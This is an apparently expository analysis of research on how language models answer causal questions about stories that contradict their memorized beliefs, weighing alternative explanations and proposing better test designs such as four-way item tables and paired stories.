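Yamin and colleagues present the synthetic accuracies only as plots, but the pattern is the same and looks stronger. GPT-4o did well on stories built from pairs that fit its beliefs and poorly on those built from anti-causal pairs. Neither chain of thought nor worked examples closed the gap. When a program read the answers off the extracted graph, GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same on conflict stories and agreement stories.

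The graph scores are harder to compare with the others because they cover every ordered pair of events in the story, while the questions cover ten sampled pairs. Most pairs in a long story aren't designed conflicts, so the graph score may come from an easier mix of items. The CauseNet results are easier to compare because all three methods are scored on the same subsets of pairs.

Larger models didn't do better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much less accurate on the synthetic conflict stories than the Llama models, which include the larger Llama 3.1 70B in the published version of the paper. Yamin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Claude may have been trained on far more data. That would fit with stronger beliefs being harder to override, but they didn't measure the strength of any model's beliefs.

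### Longer stories

Accuracy fell on longer conflict stories, but it held up much better on agreement stories told in forward order and when a program read the answers off the extracted graph. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shortcuts as stories get longer. In the first version of the paper, they also connected the decline to earlier findings that models lose track of material in the middle of long texts.

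The equations above help separate these two explanations. If longer stories only made the model read less accurately, a would fall, and accuracy would drop by the same amount on agreement and conflict items. If the model answered from memory more often, m would rise, and conflict accuracy would fall while agreement accuracy stayed the same or improved. The plots look more like a rise in m. Both could be happening at once, since a model that loses track of a long story may answer from memory instead.

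Testing only short stories can miss failures, because a model that passes on four events may still fail on twenty. An agreement score that stays high on longer stories doesn't rule out such a failure, because a model can keep scoring well from memory after it has stopped using the text.

### Forks and colliders

Real stories often branch. A fork is an event that causes several others, and a collider is an event with several causes. In the story about heavy rain, the rain is a fork, and the traffic jam caused by the outage and the flooding is a collider.

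For synthetic stories with at least four events, Yamin and colleagues generated graphs with at least one fork and one collider, and joined any remaining events into a chain. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on these stories than on simple chains, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between conflict and agreement stories. The same was true on CauseNet. Branching alone therefore doesn't explain the number of errors on conflict stories.

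Graph extraction didn't help much with branching stories. One likely reason is that the order of events is enough to describe a chain but not a branching graph. In the rain story, the outage is mentioned before the flooding but doesn't cause it, so a model that lists the events correctly can still get that pair wrong. The branching stories also weren't built to contradict what the model learned in training, so they show the effect of branching by itself. They don't test how well a model would extract a branching graph with many unlikely links.

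### What the model writes before a wrong answer

A wrong "no" to a direct question doesn't show how the model reached it, but chain of thought provides some evidence. In the first version of the paper, Yamin and colleagues report that when GPT-4o failed on synthetic items, it often acknowledged that the story contained the causal link, then called it "not logical and counter-intuitive" and answered "no". It did this even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore outside information.

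In the job story, such reasoning would get as far as the cheerfulness and then conclude that stressful jobs don't make people happy. Giving the model a clearer story wouldn't help, because it has already used the sentence about sleep and euphoria to find the right answer. It then replaces that answer with the answer to a different question, whether the link makes sense.

On the CauseNet stories, Yamin and colleagues describe a slightly different pattern, in which the model used its own causal knowledge to justify its wrong answer. If the model replaced one of the links in the story's causal chain with one from its own knowledge, a reader can find where by looking for the first statement in the reasoning that the story contradicts.

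These observations are qualitative, and Yamin and colleagues don't count how many failures were of each kind. A written explanation also may not show how the model reached its answer, since the model could have reached "no" first and generated reasons afterwards. Even so, a passage that correctly states the story's link is good evidence that the model could find it. Testers can therefore learn more from the reasoning by sorting failed items into three groups: the model never mentions the link, states it wrongly, or states it correctly and then rejects it.

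Chain of thought also helped more in the first version of the paper than in the second. With the first version's looser definition of a conflict, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on model-written CauseNet stories from about 65 to 81 percent. With the second version's stricter definition, it raised accuracy from 67 to 73 percent. Chain of thought may be enough to overcome the weak beliefs that the looser definition included, but not firm ones. A tester could check this by comparing how much it improves accuracy for each kind of belief.

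### Answers that disagree with the model's own graph

Yamin and colleagues also measured consistency, how often a model's yes/no answers match the graph it extracted from the same story. On synthetic stories with randomly chosen events, the answers mostly matched the graph when the story was in forward order but differed greatly from it in reverse order.

The paper doesn't report consistency for conflict items, but its results table shows the minimum rate at which the graph and the direct answer disagreed. On web sentences, GPT-4o's graph gave the right answer for 93.2 percent of conflict items, and its direct answer was right for 52.1 percent. Even if every item with a correct direct answer also had a correct graph, the graph implied "yes" and the model answered "no" on 41.1 percent of items. For model-written stories the minimum is 31.5 percent. For agreement items with web sentences it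 is only 7 percent.

So for a large share of the conflict items, GPT-4o could produce a graph that contained the right answer but still gave the wrong one when asked. The failure seems to lie in how the model answers the question, since an obscure story or an inability to work out the order of events would not easily explain these errors.

The graph-plus-story method tests this more directly because it gives the model the extracted order. On the synthetic conflict stories, it did far worse than the extracted graph alone. The model had the story and a list of its events in causal order, with an explanation of how to read the list, and still often answered "no". In the first version's closing discussion, Yamin and colleagues suggest that using the graph together with the story can also reduce the failures. Their plots gave little support for that, and in the published version they state that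 the benefit of the graph disappears when the model is given the story again.

Yamin and colleagues conjecture that extracting a graph forces the model to use the whole story, whereas a question about one pair lets it rely on prior knowledge of that pair. They acknowledge in the first version that they haven't shown this. The format may also matter, because a model asked about one pair can reject a link that seems illogical by answering "no", but the extraction prompt requires a chain containing every event, so the model can only choose their order.

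Yamin and colleagues also compared the extracted graphs with the true ones by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. The average distances were small, and for GPT-4o they were no larger on conflict stories (0.09) than on agreement stories (0.13). Under the definition they quote, however, the changes only have to produce a graph of the same shape, and any two chains of the same length have the same shape. Unless the software also matches the names of the events, a chain in completely the wrong order gets a distance of zero, so accuracy on pairs is the safer measure for chains.

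### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of these experiments on models released in 2026. The newest model Yamin and colleagues tested is GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They ran it at its high reasoning setting, and it did much better than GPT-4o on the synthetic conflict stories. They conclude that a model's capacity for explicit reasoning matters more than its size.

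That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one reasoning model, which differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in how long it reasons. Running the same model at low and high reasoning settings would be a better test. They ran GPT-5 Thinking only on the synthetic stories, so the CauseNet percentages are for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, not current models.

They also note that GPT-5 Thinking made some mistakes on the easy forward-order stories, where several older models were nearly perfect, and take this as a sign that it was reasoning rather than using a shortcut. Mistakes alone are weak evidence for that, because a model that reasoned carefully about a short, explicit story should get it right. The errors could equally be ordinary lapses.

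Related work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether the problem has gone away. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026) reports that reasoning models still have trouble recognising incoherent stories. Models were more sensitive to an event that didn't fit its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a vegetarian character ordering a cheeseburger. A reader can notice the rain using general knowledge, but must remember that Mary is a vegetarian to notice the problem with the cheeseburger. This suggests the same reliance on typical facts, though the task is different and has no conflict items in the sense used here.

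Saklad and colleagues found that the best model on their benchmark of academic texts reached an average F1 score of only 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines the share of reported causal links that are correct with the share of true links that the model found. Extracting causes from long, technical text therefore remained difficult for the models they tested. The benchmark doesn't compare texts that contradict the causal relations a model has memorized with texts that agree with them, so we can't tell from the score how much of the difficulty came from memory.

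## Ruling out other explanations

With direct questions, GPT-4o scored more than 30 points lower on conflict items than on agreement items. Reliance on memory would produce that gap, but so would anything else that makes conflict items harder or their answer key less reliable. The model might be sensitive to the order of events in the story, be inclined to answer "no", or handle unfamiliar material badly. The answer key might also be wrong if the two ends of a chain are not really cause and effect. These explanations would produce different patterns of errors, so a tester can usually tell them apart by adding the right items.

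### The order of events in the story

Stories usually mention causes before effects, so a model could do well by assuming that whatever comes first is the cause. Yamin and colleagues tested this with stories that a language model wrote about random events, some in forward order and some in reverse. One reversed story opens with guests bouncing at a trampoline park party, which a food truck rally earlier that day had led to, and mentions the film festival that started the chain only at the end.

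GPT-4 did well on the forward stories, but its accuracy on the reversed ones was close to chance at every length, and neither chain of thought nor worked examples helped. The stories were clear enough, since some of the paper's authors recovered the correct order from 94 percent of a sample of 50 without seeing the graphs.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained existing models further on synthetic text about fictional events. When the text always mentioned X before Y, the models inferred that X causes Y, regardless of which event happened first. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rewrote each text in two versions, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. Some models did significantly worse when the effect was mentioned first, especially if the text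 only implied the causal link.

The order of events can't explain the errors on the conflict stories, because those stories were all in forward order. On the CauseNet questions, a model that took the first event to be the cause would have answered "yes" every time and got every conflict item right. In forward-order stories, this shortcut therefore hides reliance on memory.

In the first version of their paper, Yamin and colleagues also varied order and conflict together. These are GPT-4o's scores on direct questions about the CauseNet stories, using the looser definition of a conflict:

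| Text | Items | Forward order | Reverse order | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | agreement | 97.9% | 95.9% | −2 |
| Model-written | conflict | 65.5% | 45.6% | −20 |
| Web sentences | agreement | 95.5% | 92.4% | −3 |
| Web sentences | conflict | 48.0% | 27.4% | −21 |

Scores barely dropped on agreement items when the stories were reversed, probably because the model could get those items right without reading the story properly. If reversed stories were only harder to read, scores should have dropped on both kinds of item. The estimate of how often the model answered from memory, m, rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on the model-written stories and from 0.48 to 0.65 on the web sentences, so GPT-4o seems to have relied on memory more often when the text was awkward.

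The order shortcut may have contributed, because it also leads to "no" in a reversed story. But if it were the only cause, the agreement scores would have fallen sharply too. Chain of thought recovered much of the loss, raising the reverse-order conflict scores to 67.8 percent on model-written stories and 49.4 percent on web sentences.

In graph extraction, where memory plays little part, reversing the web sentences lowered accuracy by similar amounts on both kinds of item. Accuracy fell by 30 points on agreement items, to 57.9 percent, and by 33 points on conflict items, to 53.1 percent. Both scores are very low, since putting the events in random order would score about 50 percent. A tester should therefore tell agreement and conflict stories in the same order.

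### A habit of answering "no"

On every conflict item in the CauseNet test, the model's memory gives "no" and the story supports "yes". A model biased toward answering "no" would therefore lose points on these items whether or not it relied on memory. GPT-4o can't have been answering "no" to everything, because the correct answer to the agreement items is also "yes" and it got almost all of those right on the model-written stories. But it could still have answered "no" whenever it was unsure, and it was probably unsure more often on conflict items, since many of them pair events that are far apart in the chain.

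Most research on GPT models reports the opposite tendency. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) found that ChatGPT often reported causal links that didn't exist, which researchers call causal hallucination, and that worked examples and chain of thought made this worse. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens because writers mark causal links with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely say that two events are unrelated, so models see few examples of the absence of causation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SERE*, still treat this overprediction as a problem to solve.

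The tendency also appears when models write. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) had models write press-release headlines about spurious correlations and checked whether the headlines implied causation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headlines did so least often, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about equal. Including the mistaken causal belief in the prompt made causal headlines more likely, especially from GPT-4o mini.

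A model that infers causation too readily will answer "yes" too often, which raises its score on the CauseNet conflict items and makes it look less reliant on memory than it is. If GPT-4o also has this tendency, the true effect of memory is larger than the gap.

But models differ. Zhao and colleagues describe "causal neglect" in Alibaba's Qwen models, which often decline to infer a link on the grounds that the text gives too little information, even when it gives enough. Yu and Zhou (2026) report in *Caliper* that, among small models answering CLadder's questions about interventions, Mistral-7B answered "yes" 81 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" 71 percent of the time. A tester therefore has to measure each model's own tendency toward "yes" or "no", and can't do so with the CauseNet questions because "no" is never the correct answer.

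The solution is to vary the model's belief and the story's answer independently, which gives four kinds of item. The job story can supply all of them:

| | Story supports "yes" | Story supports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory gives "yes"**: did the job cause the lack of sleep? | The demands of the job keep her awake. | The job is stressful, but she sleeps well until a neighbour buys a rooster, and only the rooster keeps her awake. |
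| **Memory gives "no"**: did the lack of sleep make her happier? | The lack of sleep heightens her euphoria. | The lack of sleep makes her irritable. |

The stories in the right-hand column have to rule out the link. If a story doesn't mention why she is awake, a model that attributes it to the job is rightly using general knowledge to fill the gap.

The next table shows how five imaginary models would score on such a test. All the numbers are invented.

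| Imaginary model | Memory yes, story yes | Memory no, story no | Memory no, story yes | Memory yes, story no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the story and is right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Always answers from memory | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers from memory 35% of the time and otherwise reads | 97% | 97% | 62% | 62% |
| Reads, but loses a third of its correct "yes" answers on unusual links because they are hard to follow | 95% | 95% | 63% | 95% |

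The CauseNet test has only the two kinds of item on which the story supports "yes". The last two models score almost the same on those items, with 97 and 62 percent for one and 95 and 63 percent for the other, although only one of them ever answers from memory. The last column distinguishes them, because a model that relies on memory also fails when the story contradicts a familiar link, while a hesitant reader gets those items right.

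Testers should report all four scores. Averaging the two conflict scores would give the hesitant reader 79 percent, compared with 95 percent on agreement items, and wrongly suggest that it relies modestly on memory.

The tester could also replace the yes/no question and ask whether the lack of sleep made her happier, less happy or neither. A habit of answering "no" would then have no effect, but the tester should shuffle the options in case the model tends to pick the first.

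### When "no" may be the right answer

Yamin and colleagues count every event in a chain as a cause of every later event. Philosophers dispute whether this is always right. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it is odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

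Yamin and colleagues defined an arrow in their synthetic stories to mean that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The hiker would have survived without the boulder, so by that definition the boulder did not cause the survival, even though both arrows linking them are correct. The answer key for indirect pairs therefore also assumes that the first event in a chain of arrows causes the last.

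Whether the assumption is reasonable for the chain higher prices → reduced demand → lower prices depends on the text. In the version that GPT-4o wrote, prices rise across a market, consumers cut back, and suppliers have to lower their prices to win buyers back. The lower prices come later in the same market and wouldn't have happened without the earlier rise, so "yes" is a sensible answer.

In the version made of web sentences, by contrast, the first sentence is a generalisation that higher prices usually reduce demand. The second, about farm exports, attributes lower prices to reduced demand and to more competition for soybeans and corn. Nothing in the text connects the reduced demand for those exports with an earlier rise in prices, so a careful reader could answer "no" from the text alone.

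If doubtful inferences explain the errors, models should err mostly on indirect pairs and rarely on links that the story states outright. The accuracy table for the CauseNet stories combines the two types of question. A tester can separate them by asking about stated links that conflict with memory, such as whether lack of sleep made the woman happier. A "no" to that question is wrong even if causation doesn't carry along the chain.

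Some evidence already suggests that this isn't the main problem. In the graph-plus-story method, the prompt states the assumption, yet GPT-4's answers about the synthetic conflict stories were still far less accurate than the graphs it extracted. In the reasoning that Yamin and colleagues quote, the model also rejects the link as illogical, rather than accepting both steps and then questioning whether the first event caused the last.

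Graph extraction can't settle the matter, because its scoring assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A model that understood the story perfectly but did not accept that inference would get full marks for its graph and low marks for its answers. Some of the mismatch between GPT-4o's graphs and its answers may therefore come from this assumption.

Joining web sentences that don't belong together creates a similar problem, but it can't explain the 33-point gap between the two kinds of item in the model-written stories, which have no such joins.

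### Replacing familiar words with placeholders

Unfamiliar links alone don't seem to explain why the conflict stories are hard. If they did, GPT-4 should have done just as badly on the stories about random events. Few people expect a film festival to lead to a trampoline park party, yet the model handled such chains well in forward order. It may have done so by assuming that the first event was the cause, but it could have used the same shortcut in the conflict stories, and it still did badly on them.

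A more thorough way to remove beliefs is to remove the words that evoke them. Yu and Zhou did this with CLadder, whose questions give probabilities and ask for a yes/no answer. They replaced the names of things with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but kept the numbers and causal wording. They reasoned that a model working from the causal structure should give the same answers as before.

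They also used two multiple-choice benchmarks. CRASS asks what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE asks for everyday causes and effects. The table gives average accuracy before and after the change for five small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and nine large ones, with 70 billion or more:

| Benchmark | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
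| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, lost less than the large models' average on all three benchmarks (3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points), though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

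Some details fit the explanation that the models answer from memory. Among the small models, accuracy on CLadder dropped most for questions about whether a treatment has an effect, which are the closest to claims like "smoking causes cancer". Accuracy fell by about 21 points on questions about vaccines but rose by 9 on questions about water. It hardly changed on questions that involved only association, not intervention.

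Even so, Caliper measures something different from a conflict test. Yu and Zhou didn't sort the questions by what each model would answer from memory. Removing the names removes both the help and the harm from memory, so the change in accuracy is the net effect. A drop means that familiar words helped more than they hurt, but it doesn't show that a model would answer from memory when memory and the text conflict.

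The replacement also damaged some of the questions. In one of the three examples that Yu and Zhou print, "freckles" becomes X3 in the premises, but the question asks about X2, which stands for "treatment". In another, the premises still mention people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". A perfect reasoner could get these wrong. Yu and Zhou chose the examples for their large drops in confidence, so they may not be typical. Still, anyone reusing the method should check that names match throughout.

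Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some sentences became ungrammatical, but argue that this wasn't the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because the drop disappeared on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. That argument is weak because the models that still gave varied answers to those questions scored near chance before the change, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are even harder to interpret, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in both. Questions about everyday causes depend on knowing what the nouns refer to, so a person would do badly on the altered questions too.

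Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many of CLadder's questions about treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A simple classifier trained on surface features of the text reached 87 percent accuracy. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 points.

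They also found that deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong, so replacing several words could lower a score even if the model's causal beliefs play no part. Clarke and colleagues add that the researchers who built CLadder had tried nonsense words and seen essentially no change. The drop of about 7 points on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of reliance on memory.

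### Same events, opposite answers

In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of similar questions that are about the same events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the answer is "no" to whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and "yes" to whether the monsoon causes both. They put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test, so a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get the test question wrong.

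They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions about each of three causal structures:

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped from the training objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

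Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of answer-only training to the model's reliance on similar wording. But a model that consistently copied the paired answer would score close to zero, and this one scored about the same as it had without training, so it may have learned very little. Written reasoning improves the results greatly, but it follows fixed templates, which the model may have learned to reproduce.

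CausalFlip tests whether similar wording in the training data misleads a model. It can't show whether a model ignores a story, because the test questions come without one. The correct answer about the monsoon is also true in the real world, so a model that relied on what it knew about monsoons would be right.

This pairing is still useful for stories. A tester can write two stories about the same events, with the stressful job making the woman happier in one and miserable in the other, and ask the same question about both. A model that answers from memory, or always answers "no", gives the same answer twice and never gets both right. A model that reads with 95 percent accuracy gets both right about 90 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. Because the events and the question stay the same, unfamiliar words can't explain why a model fails to change its answer.

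A third story, with invented names for the events, would show how well the model follows a chain when it has no beliefs to draw on. The score would directly measure a, the reading accuracy in the earlier equations, which came out at 0.85 for GPT-4o's direct answers about web sentences. If the model scored about 85 percent on invented events in stories of similar length and difficulty, its 52 percent on conflict items would be hard to explain without memory. If it scored only about 52 percent, the conflict items would be no harder than other unfamiliar stories, and memory would mainly have raised the score on agreement items.

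## Questions that need both the story and outside knowledge

To answer the test questions so far, a model only had to read the story and understand its words. Other questions also need a particular fact that the text leaves out. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give this example:

"If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

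The paper is a later version of *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, and all three researchers also worked on the narrative experiments.

The answer is Italy. To reach it, a model has to accept the premise that Paris is in Italy and set aside its own belief that Paris is in France, which Yamin and colleagues call contextual override. It also has to remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which they call selective retrieval. A model that ignored all outside knowledge couldn't answer, because nothing in the question connects the tower with Paris.

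Such a reader might still guess "Italy", the only country in the question, so one correct answer doesn't show that a model has either ability. The paper's other two examples help to catch the guess:

| How the model answers | Paris in Italy: which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris in Spain: what language do Parisians speak? | New York in Canada: which country is the Eiffel Tower in? |
|---|---|---|---|
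| Combines the premise with what it knows | Italy | Spanish | France |
| Answers from memory | France | French | France |
| Repeats the place in the premise | Italy | Spain | Canada |

Only a model that combines the story with outside knowledge answers all three questions correctly. The question about New York matters most for a model trained to follow the text, because the premise has no bearing on the answer.

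These questions also depend on everyone agreeing about what else changes with the premise. The Eiffel Tower is in France only because Paris is, so if the city were in Italy, the tower would be too. The answer to the language question is less clear, because if Paris had become part of Spain last week, people there would still speak French. A tester should therefore choose premises for which it is obvious which other facts depend on the changed one.

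### What a reader may bring to a story

Philosophers face the same question about novels, which leave most facts about their worlds unstated. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposes that a statement is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours among those where someone tells the story as known fact. In the job story, people still need to eat and offices still have managers, because nothing in the text requires otherwise. Lewis's second version uses the worlds closest to what the story's original community believed. If that community thought the sun circled the earth, then it does in their stories, even those that never mention it. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, build on the second version and treat reading fiction as make-believe revision of one's beliefs. Override and selective retrieval require something similar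 of a model.

### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested causal versions of these questions on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking. Each prompt tells the model to assume that one event causes another, then asks whether one event "logically" causes another. They used four kinds of premise:

| Premise | Example | Question | Is memory enough? | Accuracy without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
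|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Excessive rain causes flooding. | Does it damage infrastructure? | yes | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adding | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. | Does it improve Timmy's health? | no | 60–75% | about 90% |
| Contradicting | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. | Does it promote cactus growth? | no | near 50% | slightly higher |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | yes | high | higher |

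The accuracy figures without fine-tuning cover GPT-4o with direct questions, GPT-4o with chain of thought, and GPT-5. With irrelevant premises, GPT-5 was almost perfect.

The models did well on questions they could answer without the premise, but much worse when they needed it. The high scores on reinforcing premises are therefore weak evidence that the models used the text. The high scores on irrelevant premises are more informative, because they show that an unrelated statement didn't distract the models from what they knew.

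Accuracy also fell as the premise became harder to reconcile with memory. Yamin and colleagues suggest that an adding premise is a weak form of contradiction, since a model probably has a mild expectation that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables. If so, the models made more errors where their beliefs were firmer, as one would expect if they relied on memory. But the researchers didn't elicit the models' beliefs about each item, so they could only guess how firm those beliefs were.

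As with the CauseNet conflict items, a score near 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean the models were guessing. The right answer to all four examples is "yes", and if that holds for the whole test, the models used the contradicting premise about half the time. This fits the researchers' observation that the models switched between stored facts and supplied ones.

Chain of thought didn't raise accuracy under contradiction much above that level. However, the chain-of-thought prompt omits the direct prompt's closing invitation to "extrapolate beyond the given context." That invitation should help on these questions, so omitting it may have cancelled some of the benefit of reasoning.

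The result for GPT-5 is more surprising. It did much better than GPT-4o on the synthetic conflict stories, where the text supplied every link. On these questions, it had to accept a strange link from the story and then supply an ordinary one from memory, and the researchers don't exempt it when they describe the fall to about 50 percent. Combining the two sources may be harder than following a strange text throughout.

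Some of the items may also be unclear. Deserts are dry by definition, so a reader who accepts that heavy rain makes them expand no longer knows what a desert is like in that world, or whether cacti would grow there. The premise about Paris changes one fact and leaves the rest usable, but the premise about deserts undermines the knowledge that the next step requires, so a reasonable person might answer "no". Yamin and colleagues also use the link from cancer to a longer life as an example here. It works better, because someone who accepts it can still infer that cancer would increase the number of pensions being paid. Anyone reusing the test should check that each premise leaves intact the knowledge needed for the second step.

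### Fine-tuning on 160 examples

Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning. This small amount of training raised its accuracy to about 90 percent when the premises added an unfamiliar causal link, but barely helped when they contradicted what the model had already learned.

Fine-tuning also improved GPT-4o's answers when the premise was irrelevant, but it made the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B worse on those questions. Llama may have learned to use any premise in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. A tester who fine-tunes a model to follow the text should therefore measure its accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises before and after, since a test with only conflict items would not detect this decline.

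### A small model trained from scratch

Developers train commercial models to be factual, which may make them less likely to accept a false premise. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models on an invented world, a randomly generated graph of entities and relations, each with its own token (a unit of text). The models had no real-world knowledge, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had learned.

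Each basic fact has the form (entity, relation, entity). In the earlier example, two such facts would be (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) and (Paris, country, France). Together they imply a two-step fact, (Eiffel Tower, city, country, France), in which Paris is the bridge between the two steps. The researchers trained the model on all the basic facts and some of the two-step ones until it could work out two-step facts it hadn't seen.

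They then fine-tuned it on questions that began with a counterfactual premise. The premise changed the first step in a third of the questions, as in the one about the language of Paris, and the second step in another third, as in the one about Paris and Italy. In the rest, it was irrelevant. The training questions started from only a fifth of the entities, to imitate the narrow range of data people normally use for fine-tuning.

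The model soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. That is always the right answer when the premise changes the second step, so its accuracy on those questions rose quickly, but it fell as training continued. The model never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though it had seen as many of those questions as of the others. Yamin and colleagues conclude that it could combine the premise with stored facts but couldn't learn to tell when the premise mattered.

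Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it knew, so a control experiment tested for this. The model had to write out both steps of a two-step fact, with no counterfactual premise, and it reached 100 percent accuracy. Further training alone therefore doesn't destroy the stored facts, and the problem came from learning to override them.

The small model made the opposite mistake from GPT-4o, which mostly failed by keeping its stored facts. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial models' factuality training. That is possible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. GPT-4o answered "yes" or "no" and saw 160 training examples, while the small model had to name an entity and could answer a third of the questions correctly by copying. Llama's drop in accuracy on irrelevant premises suggests that a commercial model can also learn to make the small model's mistake.

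In another experiment, the researchers mixed the counterfactual questions with the facts during the original training. Accuracy approached 100 percent even on the hardest kind of question for the model. Marking each counterfactual question with a special token sped up training but wasn't necessary. So a small network can learn to override facts selectively if it does so while still learning them.

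Yamin and colleagues warn that training on counterfactual examples can also harm performance on factual questions, and conjecture that counterfactual and factual examples pull the model's weights in different directions. Their results show little sign of such harm. A model can answer questions with irrelevant premises only from stored facts, and accuracy on those questions also approached 100 percent. A more practical problem is that only developers can change a model's original training. Results from an invented world with a few relations also don't show how many counterfactual examples a commercial model would need.

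### When memory has nothing to say

A model might fail on premises that contradict its memory because it handles all unfamiliar causal links badly. We can check this by testing it on links that are unfamiliar but don't contradict its memory. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind, with 4,145 short texts and three multiple-choice questions about each.

The texts come from existing collections of news and Wikipedia passages in which people had marked causes and effects. Li and colleagues gave each pair of events, without the text, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model, and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. In one example, the band Godflesh missed its first concert because of permit problems. Most of the pairs probably have links like this one, which is plausible but can't be known from general knowledge.

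The three questions about each text correspond to three levels of causal reasoning. In one text, doctors left a heart patient's blocked artery untreated for four hours while part of the heart muscle died.

| Level | Question about the patient | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | What caused the poor blood supply? | 87.9% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Intervention | What will happen if doctors reopen the artery? | 78.0% | 81.9% | 92.8% |
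| Counterfactual | Would earlier detection have reduced the damage? | 67.4% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

These are scores without worked examples. Guessing would give 20 percent because each question has five options. The human scores come from five students who answered 100 randomly chosen items. With so few items, the difference of about two points between people and Gemini 3 Pro on causal discovery could be due to chance, but the 18-point difference on counterfactual questions is too large to explain that way.

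The discovery scores show that models can read causal text when memory doesn't interfere. A model can't get the answer from memory, because the filter removed pairs with a familiar link. It also can't score well by choosing whatever the text mentions, because the wrong options include true statements from the text that have no causal connection to the question, and statements that swap cause and effect. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 87.0 percent, about the same as Qwen3-32B.

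GPT-4o got 87.9 percent of these questions right, but only 67.2 percent of the conflict items in model-written CauseNet stories, where guessing gives 50 percent. If unfamiliar links were enough to cause its errors, it should have done poorly on METER too. The comparison is limited because the discovery questions ask about a link that the text expresses, often in a single sentence, while many CauseNet questions require combining several. METER also doesn't let the model reject the link as illogical. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that GPT-4o is the "hesitant reader" from the earlier table, who has trouble with any unusual link.

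### Adding too much to the text

The two higher levels require a prediction about something the text doesn't describe. Li and colleagues still require the answer to follow from the text, so a model has to use just enough general knowledge to understand the situation without adding details of its own. For the heart patient, the model can safely infer that reopening the artery will restore blood flow. Adding that deaths would fall by 50 percent would be unfounded, however plausible, because the text contains no such figure.

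The counterfactual questions ask the model to suppose that something in the text had gone differently, so it must set aside a fact from the text rather than one from its training. A model that sticks rigidly to the text fails these questions, just as a model that sticks to its memory fails the question about Paris.

Every wrong option belongs to one of four types, so the choice of option gives a clue to what went wrong. Li and colleagues report each type as a share of a model's errors. Because the number of errors rises with each level, it is more useful to multiply those shares by the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives the following percentages of all questions:

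| Type of wrong answer | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in the text but causally irrelevant | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Unfounded | 1.5% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| Contradicts the text or the question | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Reverses cause and effect | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

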